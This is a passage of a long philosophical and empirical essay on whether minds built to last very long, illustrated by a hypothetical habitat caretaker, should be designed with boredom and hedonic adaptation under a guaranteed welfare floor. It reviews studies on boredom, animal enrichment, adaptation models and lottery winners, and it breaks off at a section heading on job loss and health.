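# Boredom and hedonic adaptation in minds designed for very long existence

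## A guaranteed minimum of welfare for minds built to last

Boredom is the state of wanting engagement and finding nothing at hand engaging. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a good or bad feeling while the circumstances that caused it stay the same, as when a new house stops delighting its owner after some months. Nobody chose to give people these traits, but a society that could build minds would have to decide whether to include them. The decision would matter more if those minds lasted a very long time and the society had promised each of them a minimum of welfare. It would then need to know whether boredom and fading pleasure break the promise, or whether they are drives toward novelty that a good life should keep.

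Whoever designs a mind decides in advance what it can do, want and feel. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider minds that run as software and have their own experiences and desires. They point out that natural selection tuned human pleasure to reproduction, not welfare. Hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, while boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure of anything that repeats or stays pleasant. A designer could loosen these limits in a new digital mind. Doing the same to a living human might take brain surgery or extensive drug treatment, and it could destroy part of what makes her the person she is, a risk that doesn't arise for a new mind because it has no earlier self to lose.

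Shulman and Bostrom assume that a machine with the right architecture could be conscious. The philosopher David Pearce disagrees. In the interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he argues that no ordinary digital computer can combine pieces of experience into one unified mind, however fast or complex its program, so even a perfect software copy of a brain would feel nothing. He calls this a minority view. If he is right, these long-lived minds would have to be biological, but the question about boredom and adaptation would remain.

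A digital mind could last because software does not age biologically and anyone with the hardware can copy it exactly. An operator could restore a damaged mind from a spare copy, though Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is the same person or a new one. They do not expect long life to be the default, because commercial pressure favours deleting an old mind if the operator can immediately start the newest edition on the same machine. Many digital minds might therefore die young despite their long potential lifespans. A mind will reach its millionth year only if someone protects it and keeps paying for the hardware.

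The faster a digital mind runs, the more subjective time, or time as the mind lives through it, fits into a calendar year. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that a digital mind with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than a human, perhaps millions. Such a mind would live through a million subjective years in 100 calendar years at 10,000 times human speed, or in one calendar year at a million times human speed.

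Shulman and Bostrom think subjective years are the right ones to count. Mogensen (2025) disagrees. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, he argues that the felt length of an experience does not in itself affect welfare, and he examines two accounts of what felt length might be. On the first, time seems to slow down when thoughts speed up relative to outside events, as drivers report after a crash. Mogensen answers that a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts run faster during it. On the second, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time feels longer when there are more frames per second. Mogensen doubts that frames can measure felt length, since a mind with continuous experience seems possible and would have no sensible number of frames.

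He allows that extra frames might make a pain worse if consciousness lapses between frames, because the extra frames would fill the gaps. But if frames last *x* milliseconds, gaps last *y*, and the frames keep their length, the pain grows by a factor of at most 1 + *y*/*x*, which is 2 when the gaps are as long as the frames. The factor could reach 10,000 only if conscious frames filled one ten-thousandth of ordinary waking life.

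Suppose engineers run a recording of one woman's life twice, once over decades and once within an hour, and every experience is exactly the same from the inside. Many people find it obvious that the two lives contain equal amounts of felt good and bad, but Mogensen denies it. The dispute affects how we total a fast mind's welfare. If clock time is the right measure, a thousand subjective years of misery at 10,000 times human speed count as about five weeks of misery. The dispute has less bearing on whether such a mind gets bored. That presumably depends on how often a task has recurred and what the mind remembers of it, which are the same at either speed.

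### The caretaker

Suppose a society builds a caretaker mind to maintain a virtual habitat that runs at the mind's own speed. (In a physical habitat, a caretaker running at 10,000 times human speed would wait almost fourteen subjective months for each hour to pass, and the waiting would trouble it more than the work.) Each day the caretaker checks the air and water, corrects small faults, and keeps the plants and animals in balance. It does this for a million subjective years, or about 365 million days, nearly every one like the day before. The designers can build the caretaker with or without boredom, and with or without adaptation. They have also promised it a welfare floor.

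A welfare floor is a minimum level of welfare that a society guarantees to every mind it creates. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life is going for the one who lives it. Welfare can be negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of someone who is in terrible agony and will stay in it, and whose life is worse for her than no life at all.

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it, and hedonic zero is the point at which it feels neither good nor bad. This point is a natural minimum for feelings, and Pearce treats it as a moral boundary. In Pearce and Joy's interview, he says that all that matters ethically is preventing and eventually abolishing experience below hedonic zero, and he includes boredom in what should be eliminated.

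Some writers reject a scale with a zero in the middle. *Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017), a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent suffering, proposes a scale that runs only from perfect states down to worse and worse ones. A craving for the moment to be different makes a state worse. Calm contentment is already at the top, so intense pleasure can't improve on it. A caretaker that wants something more engaging to do is below the top, however mild the wish.

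There may also be more to welfare than feeling. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in satisfying a person's desires, and some count only the desires she would have if she knew the facts. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person, but not because she enjoys or wants them.

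The caretaker is an awkward case for all of them. Suppose it feels a faint, steady pleasure for a million years and never tires of it. Its life is then uncomfortably similar to that of the oyster in the Stanford entry, which describes a choice between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster that feels slight pleasure for as long as one likes. A simple hedonist has to accept that the oyster's life becomes the better one if it is long enough, and many people refuse to accept that.

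Desire theorists face a different difficulty, because designers choose a mind's desires. Shulman and Bostrom mention a mind whose preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. A desire to service the same habitat forever would be nearly as easy to create and satisfy. Philosophers have long argued over a human version, the brilliant mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some of them say that counting grass is the best life for her if she is well informed and free of neurosis.

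On an objective list theory, by contrast, the caretaker could be content, want nothing else, and still be badly off because it has no friends and has learned nothing for half a million years. A floor at hedonic zero would not prevent this, because it protects how the caretaker feels, which only hedonists consider the whole of welfare.

### Why a floor might command agreement

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating other goods. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most of these views are pluralistic, meaning they allow that other things matter too. One common reason for holding such a view is the conviction that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. Another is the idea behind Gloor's scale, that what we call happiness is largely the absence of anything bothersome. The paper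 lists boredom among these bothersome things, along with thirst, itches and tight shoes.

The *Suffering-Focused Ethics (SFE) FAQ* distinguishes suffering-focused views from prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. If nobody suffers but some are happier than others, a prioritarian still wants to help the less happy first, which a suffering-focused view does not require. Someone with a suffering-focused view may therefore see little urgency in making any caretaker happier once all of them are free of suffering.

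Critics reply that a world of mere contentment would be monotonous. The Center answers that it looks monotonous from outside, to people with plans and ambitions who compare it with the world they want. Those who lived in it would by definition never be bored. The Center grants that people also care about accomplishments and about the course of their lives as a whole, and leaves open how to combine the two concerns. That concession matters a good deal for the caretaker, whose life any outsider would describe as monotonous but might never feel that way to the caretaker.

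A growth-oriented view gives great weight to learning, achievement, variety and development, even when they reduce comfort. It most resembles perfectionism, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka has developed from Aristotle and which holds that things are good for people because they perfect human nature. Someone with this view would ask how the caretaker has developed over its million years, and might accept some restlessness in it for the sake of that development. She need not value boredom for itself. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital "super-achievers" that pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation, and a mind like that might grow without ever being bored. Perfectionism also becomes harder to apply when designers decide what a mind's nature is. If they made the caretaker for caretaking, a perfectionist could say that it flourishes by caretaking.

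People with suffering-focused views and people with growth-oriented views can both want a guaranteed minimum of welfare. The first group may see it as nearly a creator's first duty. The second gives up little by accepting a low minimum, since a mind in agony can't learn much and the guarantee restricts nothing above that level. Shulman and Bostrom reason similarly about policy. They argue that humanity can thrive without producing superhumanly bad lives and that avoiding such misery is extremely important on many moral views, so they would include measures against it in any consensus policy, even if humans had to make some sacrifices.

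The higher the floor, the fewer people agree on it. Nearly everyone would exclude torment. A floor at hedonic zero would also rule out the frustration of a hard problem and the tedium of practice, and a growth-oriented person might object to that. Pearce would go further and remove even the faintest twinge of regret that life might not be everything one dreams of. But a suffering-focused designer could side with the growth-oriented person on keeping some boredom. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Positive Roles of Life and Experience in Suffering-Focused Ethics* argues that someone who cares only about suffering should still value whatever helps to reduce it. A little boredom might, for example, send the caretaker to look at a part of the habitat it has neglected for a century, where it finds a fault that would have hurt thousands.

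Boredom and adaptation bear on a guaranteed minimum of welfare in different ways. Boredom is an experience with a valence, so we can ask how bad a bored afternoon in the caretaker's 400,000th year felt and whether it fell below the minimum. Adaptation is a process that changes experiences, and it need not feel like anything. The caretaker's pleasure in clear water fades over many mornings, though perhaps none of them is bad. The same process would dull its distress over a fault that it cannot mend. Deleting boredom therefore removes one kind of experience, while deleting adaptation changes how long all the others, including the painful ones, keep their force.

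## Boredom: what kind of state it is, and whether it is suffering

Suppose the caretaker is bored one afternoon in its 400,000th year. Whether its creators have broken their promise depends on what boredom is and how bad it gets. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, quote what may be the most widely used definition, "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity." So a bored person isn't engaged, wants to be, and dislikes this state. She is usually restless too.

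*In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) counts someone as engaged if she is willing to make an effort and is trying to get information or meaning out of what she does, even if she is only following her own thoughts. It traces boredom to a mismatch between how engaged she is and how engaged she wants to be. A mind can therefore be bored only if it has a standard for its own engagement, keeps track of how engaged it is, and compares the two. So no task is boring in itself. A regular family meal can be meaningful without being new, and a talk in a foreign language soon bores a listener who can't follow it, however new it is to her. The caretaker's hundred-millionth water check bores it only if it wants to be more engaged than it is.

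Restlessness is a less dependable sign of boredom. In one experiment that Danckert and Elpidorou describe, people who were growing bored said they felt both more restless and sleepier, and in bodily measurements boredom has appeared as both an agitated state and a calm one. Danckert and Elpidorou conclude that boredom has no physiological signature. It is better to treat unpleasantness as a usual feature of boredom than as part of its definition. Otherwise boredom would feel bad by definition, and no experiment could test whether it does.

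The wish for engagement separates boredom from several states that people confuse with it. An apathetic person has lost that wish. Bench and Lench imagine two people in unsatisfying relationships. The bored one tries to change the relationship or looks for another partner, while the apathetic one does neither because she thinks it hopeless. Someone with anhedonia, or loss of pleasure, may still go to the concert she used to love but not enjoy the music. A tired person wants rest, even from something interesting, as a surgeon might ten hours into an absorbing operation. Depression is a disorder that can include both apathy and anhedonia, along with low mood that lasts for weeks. A depressed teenager may not want to answer a call from a friend that would cheer her up if she were only bored.

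Contented calm is the state that looks most like boredom from the outside, because very little happens in either. Danckert and Elpidorou give the example of a person reading a detective novel on the beach. She wants to relax and the book is enough for that, so nothing is missing. Defenders of contentment envision this state for a mind like the caretaker.

### Bored now, easily bored, or tired of one's whole life

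Psychologists distinguish a passing episode of boredom from boredom proneness, a lasting tendency to be bored. In *Boredom is the root of all evil*, Bieleke, Ripper and colleagues (2022) summarise research in which people high in this tendency are bored more often and more intensely, and find their lives more boring overall. They also smoke more, drink more and take more risks on the road. Boredom may not be the cause of all this, because people who are easily bored also tend to have poor self-control. Boredom proneness and self-control correlate at between −0.61 and −0.74 in earlier studies, so weak self-control could account for much of the smoking and drinking.

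Bieleke and colleagues then surveyed 636 people, measuring how easily they were bored separately from how hard they tried to avoid or escape boredom. The two were only weakly related. Some people seem to be bored often without minding it much. For a designer, how often the caretaker gets bored and how much it then wants to escape are separate settings.

A person can also feel that her whole life is empty. The usual literary example is Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who despairs at the monotony of provincial life. In *Boredom*, Fok (2026) discusses the philosopher Lars Svendsen, who traces boredom to a lack of personal meaning. She counters with the example of a traveller who has looked forward to a holiday for weeks and is bored when it comes, though she chose to go and the trip means a lot to her. Fok's own crochet is repetitive and adds no wider meaning to her life, yet it hardly ever bores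 her. So boredom and meaninglessness can each occur without the other. The caretaker might think its work worthwhile and still find some days tedious. It might also be pleasantly occupied every day and still conclude, whenever it looked back, that the million years had been for nothing, and a guarantee about how each day feels would not prevent that.

### How bad it gets

Boredom is common, but there is little laboratory evidence on it. In 2013, Bench and Lench could find only 12 experimental articles on the effects of boredom, compared with 510 articles on the effects of happiness, sadness, anxiety or anger. The best-known experiments were published a year later.

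*Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) reports eleven studies in which people spent 6 to 15 minutes alone with only their thoughts to entertain them. In one study, 15 people did this at home while another 15 read, listened to music or browsed the web. The thinkers rated their enjoyment at an average of 3.2 on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 6.9. In the most famous study, students first felt an electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then sat for 15 minutes with a button that would deliver the same shock. Of the 42 who had said they would pay, 18 pressed the button at least once (12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women). One man pressed it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues inferred that being alone with one's thoughts was so unpleasant that many people preferred pain.

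In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reexamined the same data and disagreed. Most of the 42 never pressed the button, and only 17 percent pressed it more than twice in 15 minutes. On average, even these people had rated the shock just below neutral. Of the 18 who shocked themselves, 14 said they were curious about the shock or its effects, and 4 mentioned boredom. In the studies without shocks, people on average rated the time somewhat enjoyable, somewhat entertaining and somewhat boring. Fox and colleagues add that if experimenters made people eat chocolate nonstop for 12 minutes, many would cheat or feel sick, but nobody would conclude that chocolate is unpleasant.

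Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues reply in *Would you fund this movie?* (2014) that everyone had already felt the shock, so there was little left to be curious about. They doubt that people can report their own motives accurately. They also note that the ratings covered the full 15 minutes, shocks included, so a shock that relieved boredom would have raised the rating of anyone who used it. In studies without a shock button, between 32 and 54 percent of participants admitted to breaking the rules, for instance by using their phones.

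Later experiments favour curiosity. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) tested 254 people in four studies, adjusting the shock for each person until it was slightly painful. They reasoned that someone who only wants a distraction will choose the mildest one available. In the first study, the buttons gave a weaker, a familiar, a stronger or a random shock. Of 70 people, 62 shocked themselves, and most of them tried every kind. When a new group sampled all the shocks beforehand, the share fell from 89 to 80 percent. A fall is what one would expect if curiosity played a part, but this one is modest for groups of 70 and 59. In the third study, one button did nothing, and 30 of 34 people still shocked themselves. In the last, some participants got help in thinking of pleasant things and others in thinking of their worries,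 but the number who pressed the button did not differ significantly.

The shocks are therefore a poor measure of how bad boredom feels. Even if every press had been an attempt to escape boredom, the presses would show only that many people found 15 dull minutes worse than a moment of slight pain. The ratings that Eder and colleagues collected are more useful. Participants in the first three studies found the wait moderately boring but, on average, slightly pleasant. Across all four studies, those who were more bored found it less pleasant, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.77. So boredom seems to make an experience less pleasant, but not always unpleasant.

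A longer, duller task gives a stronger result. The psychology news site PsyPost describes a study in which Chantal Nederkoorn's team at Maastricht University had 69 students watch a film for an hour, during which they could press a button to shock themselves. A third of them watched an 83-second clip of table tennis on repeat, and another third watched a sad film. According to Danckert and Elpidorou, studies that compare the two moods find that bored people shock themselves more often than sad people. Bored people may want something to break the monotony, since relieving a bad mood doesn't seem to fully explain the shocks. The result doesn't show that boredom feels worse than sadness, because a sad film holds viewers' attention and so gives them less reason to press the button.

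### Boredom without isolation

Boredom is probably at its worst in solitary confinement. Fok says that solitary confinement can do lasting psychological damage, and treats intense, prolonged boredom as an instrument of punishment and torture. In a passage from their paper quoted in the British magazine The Psychologist, Nederkoorn's team note that prisoners in solitary confinement are at increased risk of harming themselves, and suggest that an hour of monotony can set off the same mechanism in ordinary students.

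Solitary confinement takes away stimulation, human company and any say in when it will end, and the loss of any of these could cause the harm. The early lockdowns of the coronavirus pandemic present the same problem on a larger scale, because boredom, loneliness and distress all rose together. These cases don't show how much less harm a prisoner would suffer if she had company but was still bored, or if she were alone with absorbing work.

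Danckert and Elpidorou describe an experiment that separates boredom from a lack of things to look at. One group sat in an empty room with only their thoughts. Another sat in a room with a half-finished Lego puzzle and other amusements that they were forbidden to touch. The second group had far more to look at but reported more boredom. Wanting to do something and being forbidden to is apparently worse than having nothing to do. The caretaker might therefore be most bored in a lively habitat full of work that it has been told to leave to others. A mind that never gets bored could still miss company for a million years, so the caretaker's designers would have to decide separately whether it can be lonely.

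### Caged mink

Animals can't report how they feel, so Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, first predicted how different states would affect behaviour. A bored animal should take more interest in stimuli of every kind, including unpleasant ones. An apathetic animal should take less interest in everything, and an animal with anhedonia should lose interest only in things it would normally enjoy. They then presented ten stimuli to 29 mink, 13 in complex, enriched cages and 16 in plain ones. Some stimuli were unpleasant, such as puffs of air, some were rewarding, such as objects that set off chasing, and some were neutral, such as candles. The mink in plain cages approached all of them faster and paid attention to them for longer. If the cages made no difference, a gap in approach speed this large would occur by chance only about 3 times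 in 1,000.

This pattern fits boredom and counts against apathy and anhedonia, although plain-caged mink can look listless to a visitor. We would also expect it from an animal that wants stimulation but doesn't suffer from the lack of it. *New concepts in research suggest that animals suffer boredom too*, the Royal Veterinary College's summary of a review by Charlotte Burn, reports that many animals will eat food that makes them sick or press levers that switch on a very bright light to escape monotony. They presumably find the monotony unpleasant, but curiosity is a possible explanation here too. Enriched cages also reduce pacing, fur-chewing and signs of bodily stress, according to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of research on fur animals. Life in a plain cage is therefore worse in several ways, and boredom may account for only part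 of the difference.

Some philosophers would deny that a mink can be bored in the human way. Fok adopts Cheshire Calhoun's view that boredom is a wish to be free of demands about what one should be doing and how well. Only a creature that judges whether things are worth doing can feel such demands, and a squirrel, Fok says, simply eats the acorn or doesn't. This view explains why bored people so often turn to something even more pointless than the task they are avoiding. But it is too narrow to cover all boredom, because it rules out boredom in animals that cannot make such judgments, and a simpler kind of boredom would produce exactly the mink's eagerness for any stimulus. A long-lived mind might have either kind or both, and removing its duties would relieve only the kind that depends on judgment.

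### The argument that a floor must exclude boredom

The case against letting the caretaker be bored is short:

1. Boredom feels bad.
2. Whatever feels bad is suffering.
3. A welfare floor excludes suffering.

If all three claims are true, the floor excludes boredom. People can easily agree with each claim on its own, but many would reject the conclusion, I think mostly because of the word "suffering".

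The claim that boredom feels bad is the best supported of the three. Bieleke and colleagues call boredom inherently unpleasant, and the ratings in Eder's studies show that an experience gets worse as it gets more boring. Fox and colleagues object that boredom and unpleasantness are not the same thing, since people found their quarter of an hour both somewhat boring and somewhat enjoyable. Both views can be right if boredom is one unpleasant ingredient of an experience that has others, like a stiff chair at a good play. Whether a floor at hedonic zero permits boredom then depends on whether it applies to whole experiences or to every ingredient. A mildly boring but pleasant afternoon is above zero as a whole, so a floor for whole experiences permits it, but a floor for every ingredient forbids it because the boredom itself is unpleasant.

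Whatever feels bad is suffering only if we define "suffering" to include every unpleasant feeling. Everyday usage is narrower, and nobody would normally say they suffered in a slow queue at the post office. The third claim gets its appeal from this narrower sense. Nearly everyone agrees that a decent society would not create minds in order to let them suffer, because they are thinking of agony, terror and despair. Far fewer would agree that it must not create a mind that ever has to wait in a queue. The argument therefore covers ordinary boredom only if "suffering" has the wide sense, and then it relies on a minimum standard that many people have never accepted.

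In his interview with Joy, Pearce uses the wide sense of suffering throughout, and he would eliminate boredom along with everything else below hedonic zero. He is a strict negative utilitarian, for whom happiness matters only in choosing between outcomes with equal suffering. He would "walk away from Omelas", the joyful city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The same priority would also require giving up a thousand years of the caretaker's delight to spare that same caretaker one minute of boredom.

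A mind free of pain could still be disappointed or bored, so Pearce thinks that anyone who wants to end all suffering should try to make life wonderful. He wants unpleasant states to become physiologically impossible. He admits that his ethics is a minority position, but says that people of many secular and religious views could support phasing out involuntary suffering without sharing it. Because that goal covers only involuntary suffering, those supporters might let a pianist keep the tedium of practising scales, which she accepts as part of something she has chosen.

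If mild boredom counts as suffering and suffering simply adds up, the results are strange for a very long life. Suppose the caretaker is slightly bored for one hour a day. Over a million years, that comes to 365 million hours. If an hour of torture is 100,000 times as bad as an hour of slight boredom, the total is as bad as about five months of torture. A designer who could fix only one problem would then have to cure the caretaker's daily hour of boredom rather than save another mind from four months of torture.

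Many people would take that as a reason to have the floor exclude only intense or inescapable suffering. Many people with suffering-focused views are moved by the conviction that no happiness makes up for torture, and this is compatible with such a floor because it implies nothing about the boredom of waiting in a queue. The floor would permit the boredom in Wilson's laboratory, which was mild and lasted at most fifteen minutes, but it could still exclude more serious boredom. The Royal Veterinary College describes severe and prolonged boredom as torment, and Fok observes that boredom builds up, each dull moment making the next one duller, until people break off and do something else. If a caretaker could never break off, its boredom might exceed any threshold. The weakness of this view is that its defenders have to explain why boredom is acceptable at one strength but forbidden at a slightly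 greater one.

Gloor's tranquilism, the view that any craving for the moment to be different is bad, leads to a stricter verdict for a different reason. Boredom fits the description well, since Fok finds that every case of it includes a wish to stop being bored. A tranquilist can therefore call the caretaker's boredom bad without asking whether it hurts enough to count as suffering. But not every wish for engagement is a craving of this kind. The caretaker might be watching an algal bloom, eager to find out what caused it, without wanting the moment to be different. A tranquilist who condemned that eagerness would have to condemn curiosity along with boredom, and many people who dislike being bored would disagree.

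### An unpleasant feeling, an unmet desire or a missing good

So far we have considered how bad boredom feels. People who think welfare depends on more than feeling will see the harm elsewhere, and they will disagree about which caretaker needs help. The table compares four versions of the caretaker.

| The caretaker | If welfare is pleasant feeling | If welfare is getting what one wants | If engagement is good in itself |
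|---|---|---|---|
| is bored and dislikes it | Harmed, as much as it dislikes it | Harmed | Harmed |
| wants to be more engaged but feels no discomfort | Not harmed | Harmed | Harmed |
| has grown apathetic and wants no engagement | Harmed only by bad feelings or lost pleasures | Not harmed by the lack of engagement | Harmed |
| finds its daily checks absorbing | Not harmed | Not harmed | Not harmed, unless the work must also be worthwhile |

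A hedonist treats boredom as one unpleasant feeling among others and measures it the same way. If engineers could remove the caretaker's discomfort but leave the wish for engagement in place, the hedonist would have no further objection.

A desire theorist would object that the caretaker still isn't getting what it wants after that repair. She can recommend giving it better work or removing the wish. But Bench and Lench note that a bored person needn't have any definite goal beyond a change from what she is doing. It is hard to say what would satisfy so vague a desire. It may also conflict with a desire she cares about more. Fok gets bored with books she has been excited about all week, but she still wants to have read them. If only her considered desires count, her boredom might not harm her as long as she finishes the book.

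If engagement is good in itself, boredom is mainly a symptom. The harm is that nothing engages the caretaker, and this would remain even if the designers removed both the discomfort of boredom and the wish for engagement. The usual objection is that a lack of engagement doesn't harm a mind that neither wants it nor feels bad without it. One reply is that such a mind may be apathetic rather than content. Bench and Lench say that apathy comes from recognising failure or helplessness. A caretaker that had searched for something engaging for a thousand years and found nothing might give up and stop being bored, and guardians who measured only boredom would record this as an improvement.

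## Hedonic adaptation: which feelings fade and which do not

Suppose an office gets a good coffee machine. Within a week nobody notices its hum, which is habituation, a weaker response to a stimulus because it keeps recurring. The third cup of the morning appeals less than the first because of satiation, which goes away after a night's sleep. After some months a regular drinker needs two cups to feel as awake as she once did after one, because her body has developed a tolerance to caffeine. The only hedonic adaptation in this example is that a year later she is no happier than before the machine arrived, although the coffee is as good as ever.

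Many writers use "habituation" and "hedonic adaptation" loosely. *Hedonic Capital* (Graham and Oswald, 2006), for example, mentions them as two names for the way people recover from bad events and get used to good ones. A designer has to keep them apart, because a mind could have one without the other. A caretaker that never tired of a piece of music could still stop being glad that its habitat had any music at all.

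*Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a Replication Index textbook chapter on well-being, describes two ways adaptation can happen. Emotions respond mainly to change, so the excitement of a better house wears off once the old one is a distant memory. Aspirations also rise, so a phone bought in 2026 seems outdated in 2028 even if it works perfectly. The caretaker might stop feeling anything about its clear water, or it might come to want clearer water. Its satisfaction would stay flat in both cases, but in the second it would also have an unmet desire.

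A change in ratings can look like adaptation when no feeling has changed. The coffee drinker might give the office machine 8 out of 10, spend a week in Naples, and then give it 6 while enjoying every cup as much as before. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, suspects that something similar has happened in whole countries, where average life satisfaction has barely moved while incomes have risen. Using about 650,000 observations from a German survey between 1991 and 2022, he measured how much five events, including bereavement and unemployment, changed people's ratings in the short run. The average effect shrank by about 35 percent over that period. If bereavement hurts as much as it used to, each point on the scale must now cover a wider range of happiness. Harrison adjusts for people's age and for how common each event was, but losing a job may have become less painful since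 1991.

The same doubt applies to individuals. Harrison cites Daniel Kahneman's suggestion that people with spinal injuries may seem to adapt because they judge their lives by a more modest standard. If a caretaker's ratings recovered after an injury for that reason, the caretaker might still feel as bad as it did just after the injury.

### From lifting weights to the treadmill

Between the 1930s and the 1970s, the psychologist Harry Helson developed the first mathematical theory of adaptation. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces the theory from colour vision, which Helson first wanted to explain, to psychology and economics. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) describes how it works for weights. A person's adaptation level is the weight that feels neither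 heavy nor light to her, and it equals a weighted geometric mean of everything she has lifted before. If she has lifted 1, 4 and 16 kilograms and all three count equally, her level is the cube root of 64, or 4 kilograms, so a 5-kilogram bag feels heavy. A month of moving furniture would raise her level, and the same bag would then feel light.

In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this to happiness. People feel pleasure when things go better than their adaptation level, but every pleasure raises the level, so they drift back to feeling neutral. Only a constant supply of new good things could keep them happy, and Brickman and Campbell called this a hedonic treadmill. They thought that people also compare themselves with others, so that a pay rise can disappoint someone whose colleagues got a bigger one. They concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy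 childhood," since a low adaptation level makes almost everything a pleasant surprise.

Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed a different account in 1974, which Luhmann and Intelisano illustrate with a young couple on a date. The couple's joy peaks when they meet, then declines over the evening to a level that is still pleasant. When they part, an opposite feeling takes over and they are miserable for a while, but their neutral point never moves. Under this theory, a caretaker that basks in the same warm light for a thousand years keeps a little of its pleasure and suffers when the light goes out, whereas under Brickman and Campbell's it ends up feeling nothing.

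### A reference point that follows

The treadmill is easy to put into numbers. Let the caretaker's feeling be the gap between its outcome, meaning how good its conditions are, and its reference point, the outcome it treats as normal. Each day the reference point moves a tenth of the way toward the outcome:

- feeling = outcome − reference point
- tomorrow's reference point = today's reference point + 0.1 × today's feeling

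Suppose the caretaker starts at neutral and its conditions permanently improve by 10 units. Its feeling is 10 on the first day, then 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on, or 10 × 0.9ⁿ after *n* days. The feeling falls to about half its initial strength after 7 days and below 1 after 22. A permanent loss of 10 fades at the same rate, from −10 to −9 to −8.1, so the caretaker hardly minds it after three weeks.

To keep feeling 10, the caretaker would have to stay 10 units ahead of a reference point that rises by 1 unit a day, so its conditions would have to improve by 1 unit every day, for ever. Over a million years that adds up to 365 million units, or 36.5 million times the improvement that first delighted it. If its conditions instead get worse by 1 unit a day, its feeling sinks to −10 and stays there, even while its conditions are still excellent by anyone else's standard.

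The two formulas also determine the total feeling a change can produce. Each day the reference point moves by a tenth of that day's feeling, so the feelings add up to ten times the distance the reference point has moved. A permanent gain of 10 therefore produces 100 units of feeling, as much as ten days of undiminished pleasure, whether the caretaker lives for another year or another million. If the caretaker's conditions later return to where they started, the reference point does too, and the good and bad feelings cancel out.

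If losses hurt more than equal gains please, the pain of losing a luxury outweighs the pleasure it gave. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?*, use a fuller version of this model, and in their examples a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. At that ratio, if a long spell of luxury gave the caretaker 100 units of pleasure, the return to ordinary conditions would cause 225 units of displeasure, leaving it worse off than if it had never had the luxury.

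Baucells and Sarin also let the reference point depend on what other people have. Someone who is used to consuming 6 units, among people who consume 10, might treat 8 as normal and be dissatisfied with 7, even though 7 is more than she has ever had. A person who understood this would live modestly at first so that her standard of living could keep rising. That is sensible advice for a human career, but a caretaker would need its standard of living to keep rising for a million years.

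In this model old conditions count for less and less, which may be wrong for a mind that forgets nothing. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a theory by Allen Parducci in which people judge an event by how close it comes to the best they have known and how many past events it beats. One exceptionally good day would then make every later day seem worse. A human's memory of that day might fade, but a caretaker with perfect recall could go on rating its days lower because of it for 900,000 years.

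The model is certainly too simple in two ways. First, it makes everyone settle at neutral. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, summarising later revisions of the treadmill, notes that most people settle somewhat above neutral and at different levels. Adding a constant to the feeling would correct this, and proposals to raise a mind's baseline would increase that constant. Second, the model makes every feeling fade at the same speed. Baucells and Sarin let the speed differ and set it at zero for what they call basic goods, such as food, sleep, friendship and shelter. If evidence shows that friendship belongs on that list, the caretaker could enjoy company for ever without needing better company each day.

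### Lottery winners

Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published the first well-known test in 1978. They compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralyzed in accidents with 22 other Americans. According to Baucells and Sarin, the winners rated their lives at 4.0 on a five-point scale about a year after winning, and the comparison group rated theirs at 3.8. An influential 1984 review turned these findings into the claim that lottery winners are no happier than other people and quadriplegics are no less happy.

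The data don't support that claim. Graham and Oswald point out that the accident victims were less satisfied by a statistically significant margin. The winners were slightly more satisfied, but that difference could be due to chance, especially with only 22 people in a group. Replication Index adds that most of the prizes were modest and that nobody had measured the participants before their win or accident. The study therefore couldn't show whether anyone's happiness had risen and then faded.

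Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, had far better data. They analysed 3,362 survey responses from Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw, and compared players only within groups where chance had decided how much each person won. Each $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was no smaller for people who had won longer ago. The effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large and not statistically significant.

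So the winners had a small but lasting improvement in how they judged their lives, and little or no lasting improvement in how they felt. Satisfaction with their finances accounted for most of the first improvement. They spent their prizes slowly, so their circumstances stayed better too. But nobody surveyed them in the first five years after they won, so they may have been elated for a few months and then adapted, or may never have felt much happier.

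An earlier German study points to more adaptation. According to Graham and Oswald, Rafael Di Tella and colleagues followed about 8,000 people from 1984 to 2000 and could not rule out that they adapted completely to a change in income within four years, though a rise in status still made a difference. The Swedish result deserves more weight because the size of a prize is random and a rise in income is not. The studies also examined different kinds of gain, with lump sums in the Swedish study and changes in income in the German one.

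### Losing a job, a partner or one's health

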